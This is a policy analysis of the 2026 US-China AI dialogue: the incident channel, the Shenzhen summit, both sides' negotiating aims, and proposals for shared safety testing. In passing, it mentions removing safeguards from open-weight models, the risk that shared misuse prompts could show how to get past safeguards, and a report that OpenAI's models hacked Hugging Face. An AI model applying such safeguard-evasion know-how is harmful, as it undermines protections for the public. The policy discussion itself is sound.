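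Trump sounded less willing in other accounts. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes a summit at which Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. ChinaTechNews' later *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Favouring talks is compatible with opposing limits, but the Chinese readout does not mention any reservations on Trump's part.

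The White House published its fact sheet on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published the Chinese text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. Each is three sentences long, and the two match almost clause for clause.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
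| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

Both governments have now said publicly, in nearly the same words, that they agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. The similarity suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. This is a clear advance on May, when the White House fact sheet left AI out.

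The commitments are modest. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views", so a government could fully meet that commitment by attending and talking. Neither passage mentions limits on models, testing, non-state actors, weapons or chips. Neither includes the protocol on best practices that Bessent had predicted in May. As Stan points out, the White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident.

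Both passages use the phrase "next exchange", which implies that an exchange had already happened. This was probably the New York session, which Chinese officials were calling the first dialogue. On that reading, the two countries held the first session of the dialogue on 20 September and set up the dialogue itself some days later. This odd order explains why press accounts disagree about whether November's meeting would be the first or the second. The Bloomberg reporter who questioned Mao, for example, treated the new body as if it had never met.

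The White House version set the next round for "by November", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, follows it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a news flash of 26 September, describes the round as "to be held in November". A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. None was reported, so the difference turned out not to matter.

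The name matters more. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at almost everything. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because he dislikes the word "artificial". He had used it in a speech to the United Nations earlier that month. According to the fact sheet, he and Xi agreed on the term. Nothing from the Chinese side confirms this. The State Council's text uses "AI" throughout the passage, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson also used "AI" two days later. Xi may have politely agreed in conversation, or accepted that Washington could call the technology what it liked.

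Neither government has defined its term, so they could disagree about what the channel covers, though no such dispute is known. If "SI" means AI, the two texts describe the same thing. If American officials came to use it only for the most advanced models, a serious accident with an older or smaller system would count as an "AI incident" for China but not as an "SI incident" for the United States.

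ABC News' report conflates the dialogue with the incident channel. It says the two sides will use the channel to discuss risks and benefits, which is the purpose of the dialogue. The report also covers a third arrangement from the same summit, an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. China's Foreign Ministry announced this as a separate item and did not connect it with AI. The agreement is part of a much older effort to stop military accidents from escalating.

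In the days after the summit, US and Chinese officials described the dialogue differently. Stan reports that Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China valued the central role of the United Nations in governing AI and was also ready to keep talking with Washington through the new dialogue. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that Guo described such exchanges as part of building "strategic stability" between the two countries, a connection he had not made in May.

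### Preparations for November

Yuyuan Tantian's commentary in early October gave the fullest public sketch of a November agenda. It proposed settling the definition of a major risk and the rules for reporting incidents, and placing AI in a wider framework that would give China and other countries a full part in the discussion. Kratsios had just ruled out something close to the last proposal. Yuyuan Tantian is semi-official at best, and the commentary mixes an unnamed Chinese source's remarks with its own views, so it is better evidence of what people near the Chinese negotiators wanted than of an agreed agenda.

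Bessent gave an American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said Trump's coming meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews, he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He said the dialogue should also guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

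The American and Chinese lists overlap on incidents, which both governments had already agreed to address. Only Bessent's list includes pre-release testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary listed neither testing nor human authority over important decisions as an item of work. The published accounts of Bessent's speech do not mention non-state actors, the one danger he had named in public in May.

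Reports of the speech differ a little on what would happen in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says it promised "a new Shenzhen dialogue". Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) says the American side would make super intelligence a focus of its consultations with China during the summit there. Neither gives a date, venue or list of participants for a session. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In Phoenix TV's account, he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture but announced nothing about the AI talks.

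One week later, on 17 November, the eve of the summit, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange or revealed who would staff the incident channel and what should follow an alert. The trade side was moving faster. The Board of Trade, which the presidents had also agreed on in May, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 16 November, Washington announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

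### The Shenzhen meeting, 19 November

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum held its leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump and Xi met there on the afternoon of the 19th, their third meeting of the year. Over the next day, Xinhua, Trump and Bessent each gave a different account of what the two leaders had agreed on AI.

*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the Chinese readout, has one sentence on AI, at the end of Xi's remarks. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's proposal and does not record Trump accepting it. In the readout, Trump mentions "super intelligence" once, in a list of areas for more cooperation that also includes farm products and energy. In September, Xinhua reported Trump as saying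 "artificial intelligence". By November it was using his preferred term when reporting his remarks, while Xi still said "artificial intelligence".

The readout records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the "strategic stability" relationship. The plan might cover AI, but there is no mention of this in the readout, or of the dialogue, the incident channel or military uses of AI.

Trump gave a different account to NBC on the same day. He said that he and Xi had discussed SI, that both had a strong interest in it, and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. Trump described only a shared opinion that guardrails would be good, though BigGo Finance's headline reported an agreement on them.

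This is still some movement from Trump's doubts in May and September, since in Shenzhen he presented guardrails as something both leaders wanted. But he also used the summit to attack strong regulation of SI, and said he would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) described the leaders' approaches as contrasting, with Trump warning that rules could hold back innovation and Xi calling for human control. Trump would presumably accept a "minimum guardrail" only if it fell short of regulation, as shared testing methods or a telephone line might.

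Bessent gave the most specific account, which is also the hardest to confirm. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, The News International, 2026). He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026).

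If the presidents did agree to this, it would go well beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of targets, the launch of drones and missiles, cyberattacks and air defence, where machines already react faster than people can. But requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring them to be in control, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is still involved.

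Neither government has published a text containing the agreement. The closest published statement is Xi's sentence about human control, and Bessent may have been describing that sentence, or a longer conversation around it, with a military example in mind. Xi had already said much the same at the White House in September, again without mentioning weapons, so the sentence in the November readout is poor evidence of a new military commitment. The presidents could also have reached an oral understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish. Matching wording in both readouts, as there was after the Lima meeting, would be stronger evidence. Until China confirms the agreement, Bessent's statement is one official's description of a private conversation in which his own president took part. It is still some evidence, since he travelled to Shenzhen and leads on the subject, but it does not bind China.

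### Whether the November exchange took place

The presidents talked about AI in November. Searches of English- and Chinese-language news up to early December 2026 found no announcement or report of a separate session of the dialogue.

The governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The September texts mention only an "exchange", without specifying its level or format. Bessent had pointed to Shenzhen as the place since 21 September, and AI came up there between the two presidents, with He Lifeng present. If the summit counts, both governments kept their promise, but only minimally. Neither has publicly said that it does.

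Bessent and He, or their staff, may also have held an unpublicised session on the margins of the summit, but this seems unlikely. Bessent spoke to reporters on the day of the New York session, Xinhua wrote about it the next day and the Commerce Ministry confirmed it within the week. A second session would have been an easy success to report when Bessent came home looking for achievements to list, but he mentioned an understanding between the presidents instead.

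The remaining possibility is that the session was delayed. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article published by Caixin (2026) on 24 November, has a caption that still describes the next dialogue as set for November. The caption may repeat the September announcement, so it is only weak evidence that the session had not taken place by then. Xi's remark in Shenzhen that communication between the two sides' teams "must keep up" with the leaders could be another sign of delay, though he was speaking about the whole relationship rather than AI.

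The evidence points more to a slip, or to a leaders' conversation standing in for a session, than to an unannounced meeting. Either way, there is no public sign of the concrete work that the Chinese source had put off until November, including a definition of a major risk and rules for reporting one. Both governments agreed in September to set up the incident channel, but in November Bessent still described it as being established, and neither government has announced that it is working. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

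| Commitment | Announced by | Still without detail |
|---|---|---|
| A standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both, 25 and 26 September | Membership, agenda and how often it meets |
| An incident channel | Both, 25 and 26 September | What counts as an incident, who staffs the line, when it opens |
| A further exchange by or in November | Both, 25 and 26 September | Date and format; no report of a separate session |
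| Follow-up through the trade consultation mechanism | China's Commerce Ministry, 24 September | Whether the standing dialogue will stay there |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November, as an expectation | Which models and tests, and whether China agrees |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, 19 November, as a shared opinion | What they are |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Any published text, and which decisions it covers |

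## What each government wants from the talks

Neither government has published a negotiating position. Bessent is the best guide to American aims. He has explained the purpose of the talks in several interviews and speeches, though Trump has at times seemed to reject what Bessent was proposing. Chinese officials have said less. Articles in the Communist Party's newspapers give some further evidence of China's aims, and Chinese scholars have made more detailed proposals, which do not bind their government.

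### The American position

Bessent told CNBC during the May summit that the United States could hold "wholesome discussions" with China "because we are in the lead". Reuters reported that he also thought the American lead in AI was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, and that there would be no such talks if China were ahead.

He did not explain his reasoning, but it is probably that American companies encounter new dangers first because they build the most capable models, so Chinese officials can learn from them and have a reason to attend. The lead also lets American officials discuss safety without needing China to stop and wait. If China were ahead, any American proposal for shared limits would look like an attempt to catch up, and Beijing would have little reason to accept American ideas about testing. On this view, export controls and other measures that preserve the American lead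 also help keep the talks going.

This helps explain why Bessent, the official in charge of the talks, also describes China as the main danger. He said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September, less than two weeks before the New York session, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). He also expects the United States to spread its safety practices by staying ahead, and told CNBC that it would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world".

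The history of the talks supports only part of this argument. The United States also led in 2024, when the Geneva session achieved little, so a US lead is not enough to make talks work. Nobody can test whether a US lead is necessary, because China has not yet been ahead. In July, Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, that Washington had sought talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

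Bessent gave his fullest list of American aims in a speech on 10 November, which covered shared risks, misunderstandings, testing and incident alerts. According to the summary of the Treasury's text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), each country would promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its models. The Straits Times reported that he argued the need for such work would grow as the technology advanced, and that the two countries should show how competitors could also meet "the responsibilities of leadership".

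These aims require little trust because both countries lose if a criminal gang gets hold of a dangerous model or if one of them mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Bessent did not describe the misunderstanding he had in mind, but a likely example comes from the researchers at Fudan University who previewed the May summit. They wrote that AI systems reach decisions in ways that are hard to follow, so a government in a crisis may be unable to tell a technical fault from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack.

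The United States is not offering to slow AI development. "What we don't want to do is stifle innovation," Bessent said in May. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that his November speech contained no commitment to limit AI development. The administration has resisted broad restrictions because it fears weakening its position against China.

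The administration's domestic policy reflects the same preference. Trump had long favoured letting technology companies police themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). In May, Bessent described the companies' cooperation with the government as voluntary and called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "very good partners". For now, Washington is proposing an exchange of best practices, which suits that approach. American officials can tell their Chinese counterparts how they and the companies test a model before its release. They would find it harder to promise that every American company will run the same tests, because that would turn a voluntary practice into an international obligation.

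Washington also has a grievance that Bessent left off his November list. On 21 July he said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones, Asia Times reported. The method is distillation, in which developers train a new model on an existing model's answers and save much of the cost of starting from scratch. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda for Xi's visit, but the AI passages the two governments published in September do not mention it.

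### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump's public remarks in September suggested that he did not want an agreement on safety. On the 14th, as technology leaders warned about advanced AI, he claimed that the industry was already regulated and that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On the 22nd, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

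On the morning of 24 September, before he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China's position was the same, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The Associated Press took him to mean that the American legal system would keep the technology in check, in a report Naharnet carried as *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

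Xi did not seem to agree. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a few hours later, standing next to Trump, he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. Trump was partly right, though, because ChinaTechNews reports that China's Foreign Ministry had also dismissed calls that month to slow down frontier models, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. The two governments agreed on the pace of development but on little else about rules.

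Some of the companies Trump wanted to protect were asking for more regulation than he was. On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Their statements make it harder to argue that every limit would hurt American companies. But Roytburg points out that the industry was not united behind them, and that a few well-funded companies could meet extensive testing requirements most easily.

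She also noticed that the administration's public posture was inconsistent with its private diplomacy, since Bessent was proposing an alert channel to China in the same week. The two are more consistent if Trump meant regulation of companies by "guardrail", because an alert channel between governments would not regulate anyone.

Trump's tone changed after the midterm elections. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, CBS asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He said that the dangers were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails", he said, but he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

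Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in an interview that Phoenix TV republished from *Global Times* that China had already built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with specific rules for newer products such as agents. She also noted that Trump had spoken just after the elections, when Americans were opposing data centres and calling for stronger rules. She said it remained to be seen whether the federal government would do anything. The timing is consistent with an electoral explanation for his remarks but does not prove it.

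In a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage carefully. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would echo what he had told the UN.

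The choice of word matters for the talks because a president who objects only to "globalist" regulation could still accept strong rules at home, or a bargain with China alone. In both versions, however, he rejected anything that would control or stifle the technology. He spoke days after his government moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers in other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The same day, he told NBC that "minimum guardrails" would be good.

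Trump went from rejecting guardrails to accepting some, without saying which, but he still insisted that they must not cause the United States to lose its lead. Exchanging testing methods and alerts about incidents would probably meet that condition. He might reject anything he came to see as regulation, regardless of what Bessent had told the Chinese.

### The Chinese position

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that China and the United States, as leading AI powers, need to work together to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Xi made much the same point in his remark at the White House about capability and responsibility.

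This is a serious argument, because American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, the risks cross borders, and neither government can protect its people by regulating only its own companies. If both countries are responsible for the technology, both should have a say in what counts as safe, and neither should use safety as a reason to hold the other back. Guo also paired governance with development, as Chinese statements usually do, so talks limited to dangers would cover only half of what he described.

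On 1 June, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary calling for AI to become a new frontier of US-China cooperation, *推动人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域* (2026). The newspaper wrote that the two countries should combine their different strengths on the basis of mutual respect, and that competition between them was natural but should be healthy. It said the obstacle was that some people in the United States saw AI as a zero-sum game and had turned it into a political weapon, with limits on investment, chip exports and cloud computing. It added that these measures harmed companies in both countries, that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain", and that China would firmly defend its right to develop.

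Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, called this one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how AI fits into the relationship. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) read it as setting terms. "Conditions" may be slightly too strong, because the newspaper welcomed the dialogue, asked Washington to meet China halfway and did not threaten to withdraw if the controls stayed. China then held the New York session and agreed to the September texts with the controls still in place. Chinese officials will probably keep raising these complaints, but so far they have not refused to attend because of them.

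The commentary gave little space to safety, referring to risks in general terms and not mentioning cyberattacks, criminals or loss of control. It gave more space to business, including a joint project between the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and Nvidia. By late June the complaints had become sharper. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers despite what the presidents had agreed.

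In July, Beijing reportedly wanted technical rather than political talks, which looks odd given so many political complaints. It may have hoped that a technical session would leave less room for accusations about Chinese misuse of AI, which the Americans had raised in Geneva. It may also have wanted to learn how American companies test their strongest models. No Chinese official has publicly explained the preference. "Technical" talks may also cover more than technical matters, since the Fudan researchers expected talks coordinated by trade officials to deal with export controls as well as model governance.

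Some Chinese commentators suspect that Washington will use AI safety to contain China. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, argued in July that the United States was using the talks to push through global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, Asia Times reported. He thought China only wanted a fairer voice. He expected the talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology, and predicted that Washington's containment strategy would become more obvious after the midterms. *Global Times*, which belongs to the *People's Daily*, wrote that the United States no longer expected to knock China out in one blow and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

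These are press opinions, not government statements, but they have some basis. Bessent said he wanted to spread American practices and values around the world. The new chip restrictions of 16 November came less than two weeks after the elections, much as Chen had predicted. Trump also became more open to guardrails in the same fortnight, which Chen had not predicted.

A few people outside China have made related arguments. Pakistan's representative told the Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of China's new AI organisation, so it is not neutral. Clement Delangue, the French head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave a more practical example. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. He said that safeguards on closed American models blocked his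 team from using them to defend the company, so the team used an open model from China instead. His account shows that restricting open-weight models could weaken security, though it does not show that such models are safer overall.

Because Beijing is suspicious of rules made in Washington, it also finds the United Nations more attractive. Guo endorsed the UN's central role on 28 September when asked whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His colleague Mao Ning had said earlier in the year that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", as China Daily (2026) reported. She pointed to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles from 2023, and to its plan for a World Artificial Intelligence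 Cooperation Organization. She said the aim was an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI.

China launched that organisation in July. Roytburg counts 29 countries in it, none of them a major Western democracy, and says it appeals to poorer countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Asia Times counts partnerships with 28 countries, which may exclude China. In the week of the launch, Huan Yu Ping (2026), a byline for *People's Daily* commentaries on world affairs, called for global governance that would bring the benefits of AI to all countries more equally. Xi made a smaller offer of the same kind in Shenzhen in November, with $20 million for Asia-Pacific cooperation and new institutions in areas including digital technology.

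The case for the UN is that most countries have no frontier models but will have to live with their consequences, and that two governments have no right to decide for everyone else. Working through the UN is also in China's interest, because many developing countries share its objections to technology controls. Rules they helped write would probably suit Beijing better than rules it negotiated with Washington alone.

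The Fudan researchers consider support for a UN process compatible with talking to Washington. They would use the bilateral channel to manage risks such as military accidents, misuse of models and emergencies, and leave general governance to multilateral bodies.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, argues that the two governments mean different things by "strategic stability", the phrase Guo attached to the dialogue. She compared their accounts of the May summit and concluded that Washington wanted competition calm enough to produce trade deals. Beijing's version included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting each country's chosen path of development. Chinese officials could therefore treat new chip restrictions as a breach of the understanding behind the talks, even though neither of the September texts on AI mentions chips.

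### What Chinese scholars asked for

Scholars at several Chinese institutions published proposals around the time of the May summit. They do not speak for the government, though according to AI Safety in China, which collected many of the proposals, they help shape the domestic debate. Several wrote in English and may have emphasised ideas that American readers would like.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that the two countries would miss a rare chance to cooperate if they discussed AI only as a rivalry. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic, so she suggested that experts compare methods for evaluating safety, agree on terms and rehearse AI emergencies, together or in parallel. She also wanted a way for the governments to communicate about incidents, because one side could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.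 In September she argued in *Foreign Policy* that talks could not end the rivalry but could build technical confidence and keep competition from turning into a crisis, according to the Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026).

Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wanted a broader agenda. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, he proposed that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He wanted them to build on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons and also discuss AI's effects on jobs, its use for climate and public health, and ethical and legal problems. This agenda would be closer to the Foreign Ministry's pairing of development and governance, but it might give a new dialogue too many topics to cover well.

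Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was the most explicit about what China should refuse. She acknowledged in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026) that the United States still had an advantage in several fields. She wanted both sides to share incident reports, model evaluation methods and experience with red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), but the exchange had to be mutual. AI Safety in China quotes her as writing that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined by itself. She would limit the talks to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that security did not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. She also insisted on a place for developing countries.

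Zhao Minghao, also at Fudan, recommended a "gradual, pragmatic, and modular" dialogue in the title of his contribution to the Shanghai Forum (2026). A modular dialogue would presumably let the two sides make progress on one subject while stuck on another.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank whose 13 May essay cited Mythos, had larger ambitions. Its researchers warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other emergencies. They argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system of governance. This is in some tension with Mao's view that AI does not belong to the major powers, although the researchers wanted the two countries to involve others.

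The scholars' position is closer to Bessent's than the position of the *People's Daily* is. Xiao and Cai both asked for exchanges on testing and alerts about incidents six months before Bessent told his New York audience that he expected them. In AI Safety in China's summaries, none of the scholars made this work conditional on ending chip controls. It is not known how far the officials who prepare the talks agree with the scholars.

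### Where the stated aims match and where they conflict

| | Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Serious incidents | Wants a direct line for alerts | Has agreed to set one up |
| Match | Human control | Wants human judgment in command of AI | Wants AI always under human control |
| Match | Pace of development | Will not slow American companies | Has dismissed calls to slow frontier models |
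| Compatible | Scope of the talks | Shared risks and methods of testing | Risks, together with development and wider cooperation |
| Compatible | Misuse | Named non-state actors as the danger in May | Speaks of misuse in general; some scholars name non-state actors |
| Compatible | Place of the dialogue | A channel between two governments, and no more | One channel alongside the UN |
| Conflict | Limits on chips, cloud computing and investment | Protect the lead that makes talks possible | Obstruct cooperation and harm both countries' companies |
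| Conflict | Who writes the rules | American practices, spread around the world; no global control | The UN as main channel, with a say for developing countries |

On some points, the two governments agree less than they appear to. Human control remains undefined, and only the American side has reported the agreement on military decisions that Lawder and Chiacu covered. The governments' similar positions on the pace of development make the talks easier to hold, because neither side has to fear a demand to stop. They also rule out a slowdown, which some people in the industry consider necessary.

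The compatible aims could conflict if the dialogue succeeds. Officials can describe their testing methods to each other without settling who has authority over the rules. If they tried to make those methods a common standard, Beijing would want other countries involved, and Washington would see this as the drift towards global governance that Kratsios warned against in September.

The two governments already disagree over technology controls. Bessent thinks China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead, which gives him a reason to keep the controls that help preserve that lead. The *People's Daily* regards those same controls as the main obstacle to cooperation. An American concession on chips would therefore remove China's chief complaint and, if Bessent is right, some of China's reason for talking.

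## The case for narrow technical cooperation

Most American supporters of the talks accept that neither country will slow its AI development. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) said so in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* two days before the New York session, and added that the two countries still had plenty to talk about. Gina Raimondo (2026), Biden's commerce secretary, argued in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* a week after Xi's visit that the United States should outcompete China on the technology and work with it on the risks. Her department had run the export controls that Beijing objects to, so supporting the talks does not require opposing the controls.

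The case for narrow technical cooperation rests on three claims: some harms from AI cross borders, neither government can contain them alone, and some knowledge makes AI safer without giving away an advantage. If all three are true, each country gains by sharing that knowledge with its rival, even without goodwill between them. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues, in terms an American hawk might accept, that the United States can have a national security interest in cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing its own AI development.

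### Why one country's safeguards matter to the other

Singer points out that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company in San Francisco or Shenzhen built it. Strict rules at home therefore give only partial protection. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls this "safety arbitrage" in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview published before the May summit. Malicious users look for the least restrictive model available in either country. If every American company's model refused to help plan a cyberattack but a Chinese model of similar ability agreed, the refusals would barely hinder the attacker. Chinese rules have the same weakness if an American model is less restrictive.

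The case for cooperation is more convincing for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. A government can protect its banks from hackers by fixing the banks' software, whatever AI models the hackers use, but it can't protect a population from a new disease as quickly.

Open-weight models also limit what shared safety practices can achieve. A Chinese company could adopt every American safety practice, and users could still remove the safeguards soon after it published the model. With better tests, the company would at least know more about the model before releasing it. MacCarthy and Schonander would like the two countries to work together on the unsolved problem of removable safeguards, without the United States pressing China to stop publishing its models.

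Supporters cite a Cold War precedent for safely sharing technical knowledge with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Neither country had to give up a warhead. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI is a harder case because a permissive action link is a separate part of a weapon, whereas a safety technique often changes the model itself and can make it more useful.

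### How the proposals differ

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which demands the least of the two governments. Each country would reduce the risks of its own models for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the talks would help both do this better. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan concedes that this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

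MacCarthy and Schonander adopt his idea with stricter limits. Neither side would adopt a test or restrain its companies on condition that the other did the same. They cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. On their reading, each president already thought it wise to keep humans in control of the decision to use those weapons, and officials negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Their initial list of risks covers help with cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had built some confidence. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, would seek more ambitious agreements that constrain China's development of AI and, modestly, American capabilities.

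Chan wants the two countries to agree on more, including common non-binding guidelines for frontier models, with shared definitions of high-risk uses and baseline restrictions on dangerous behaviour. He worries about arbitrage, because parallel efforts could still leave one country's models much less restricted than the other's. He also wants the governments to share limited information about attempted misuse, including examples of prompts, the models' outputs and the kinds of groups responsible. Companies could then recognise a tactic that criminals had already tried elsewhere. But the recipient could also learn from a successful prompt how to get past a company's safeguards, so sharing this information would need more care than discussing how to organise tests.

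ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, also proposes joint research and argues that the two countries need no shared laws for it. Joint research would bring their specialists into closer contact than any of the other proposals here.

People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful than people who attend unofficial dialogues. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled thirteen experts for an article that ChinaTalk published before the September summit. Seven were former American officials with experience of US-China dialogues, and six took part in Track 2 meetings or worked on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on importance and on the chance of progress in government talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance, nuclear risk and the use of new models to close security holes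 in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics were AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. He thinks the first three scored highly because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align. The ratings can't settle what is feasible, because they come from only thirteen people, drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts. Still, the most sceptical respondents doubted the prospects of cooperation rather than its worth.

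### What a test for extreme risks involves

Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks before their release. He compares this to the crash tests carmakers do before they sell a car. AI tests, by contrast, are new, complex and mostly unstandardised in both countries. After a model's release, developers may also update it, and users may discover abilities that nobody had noticed.

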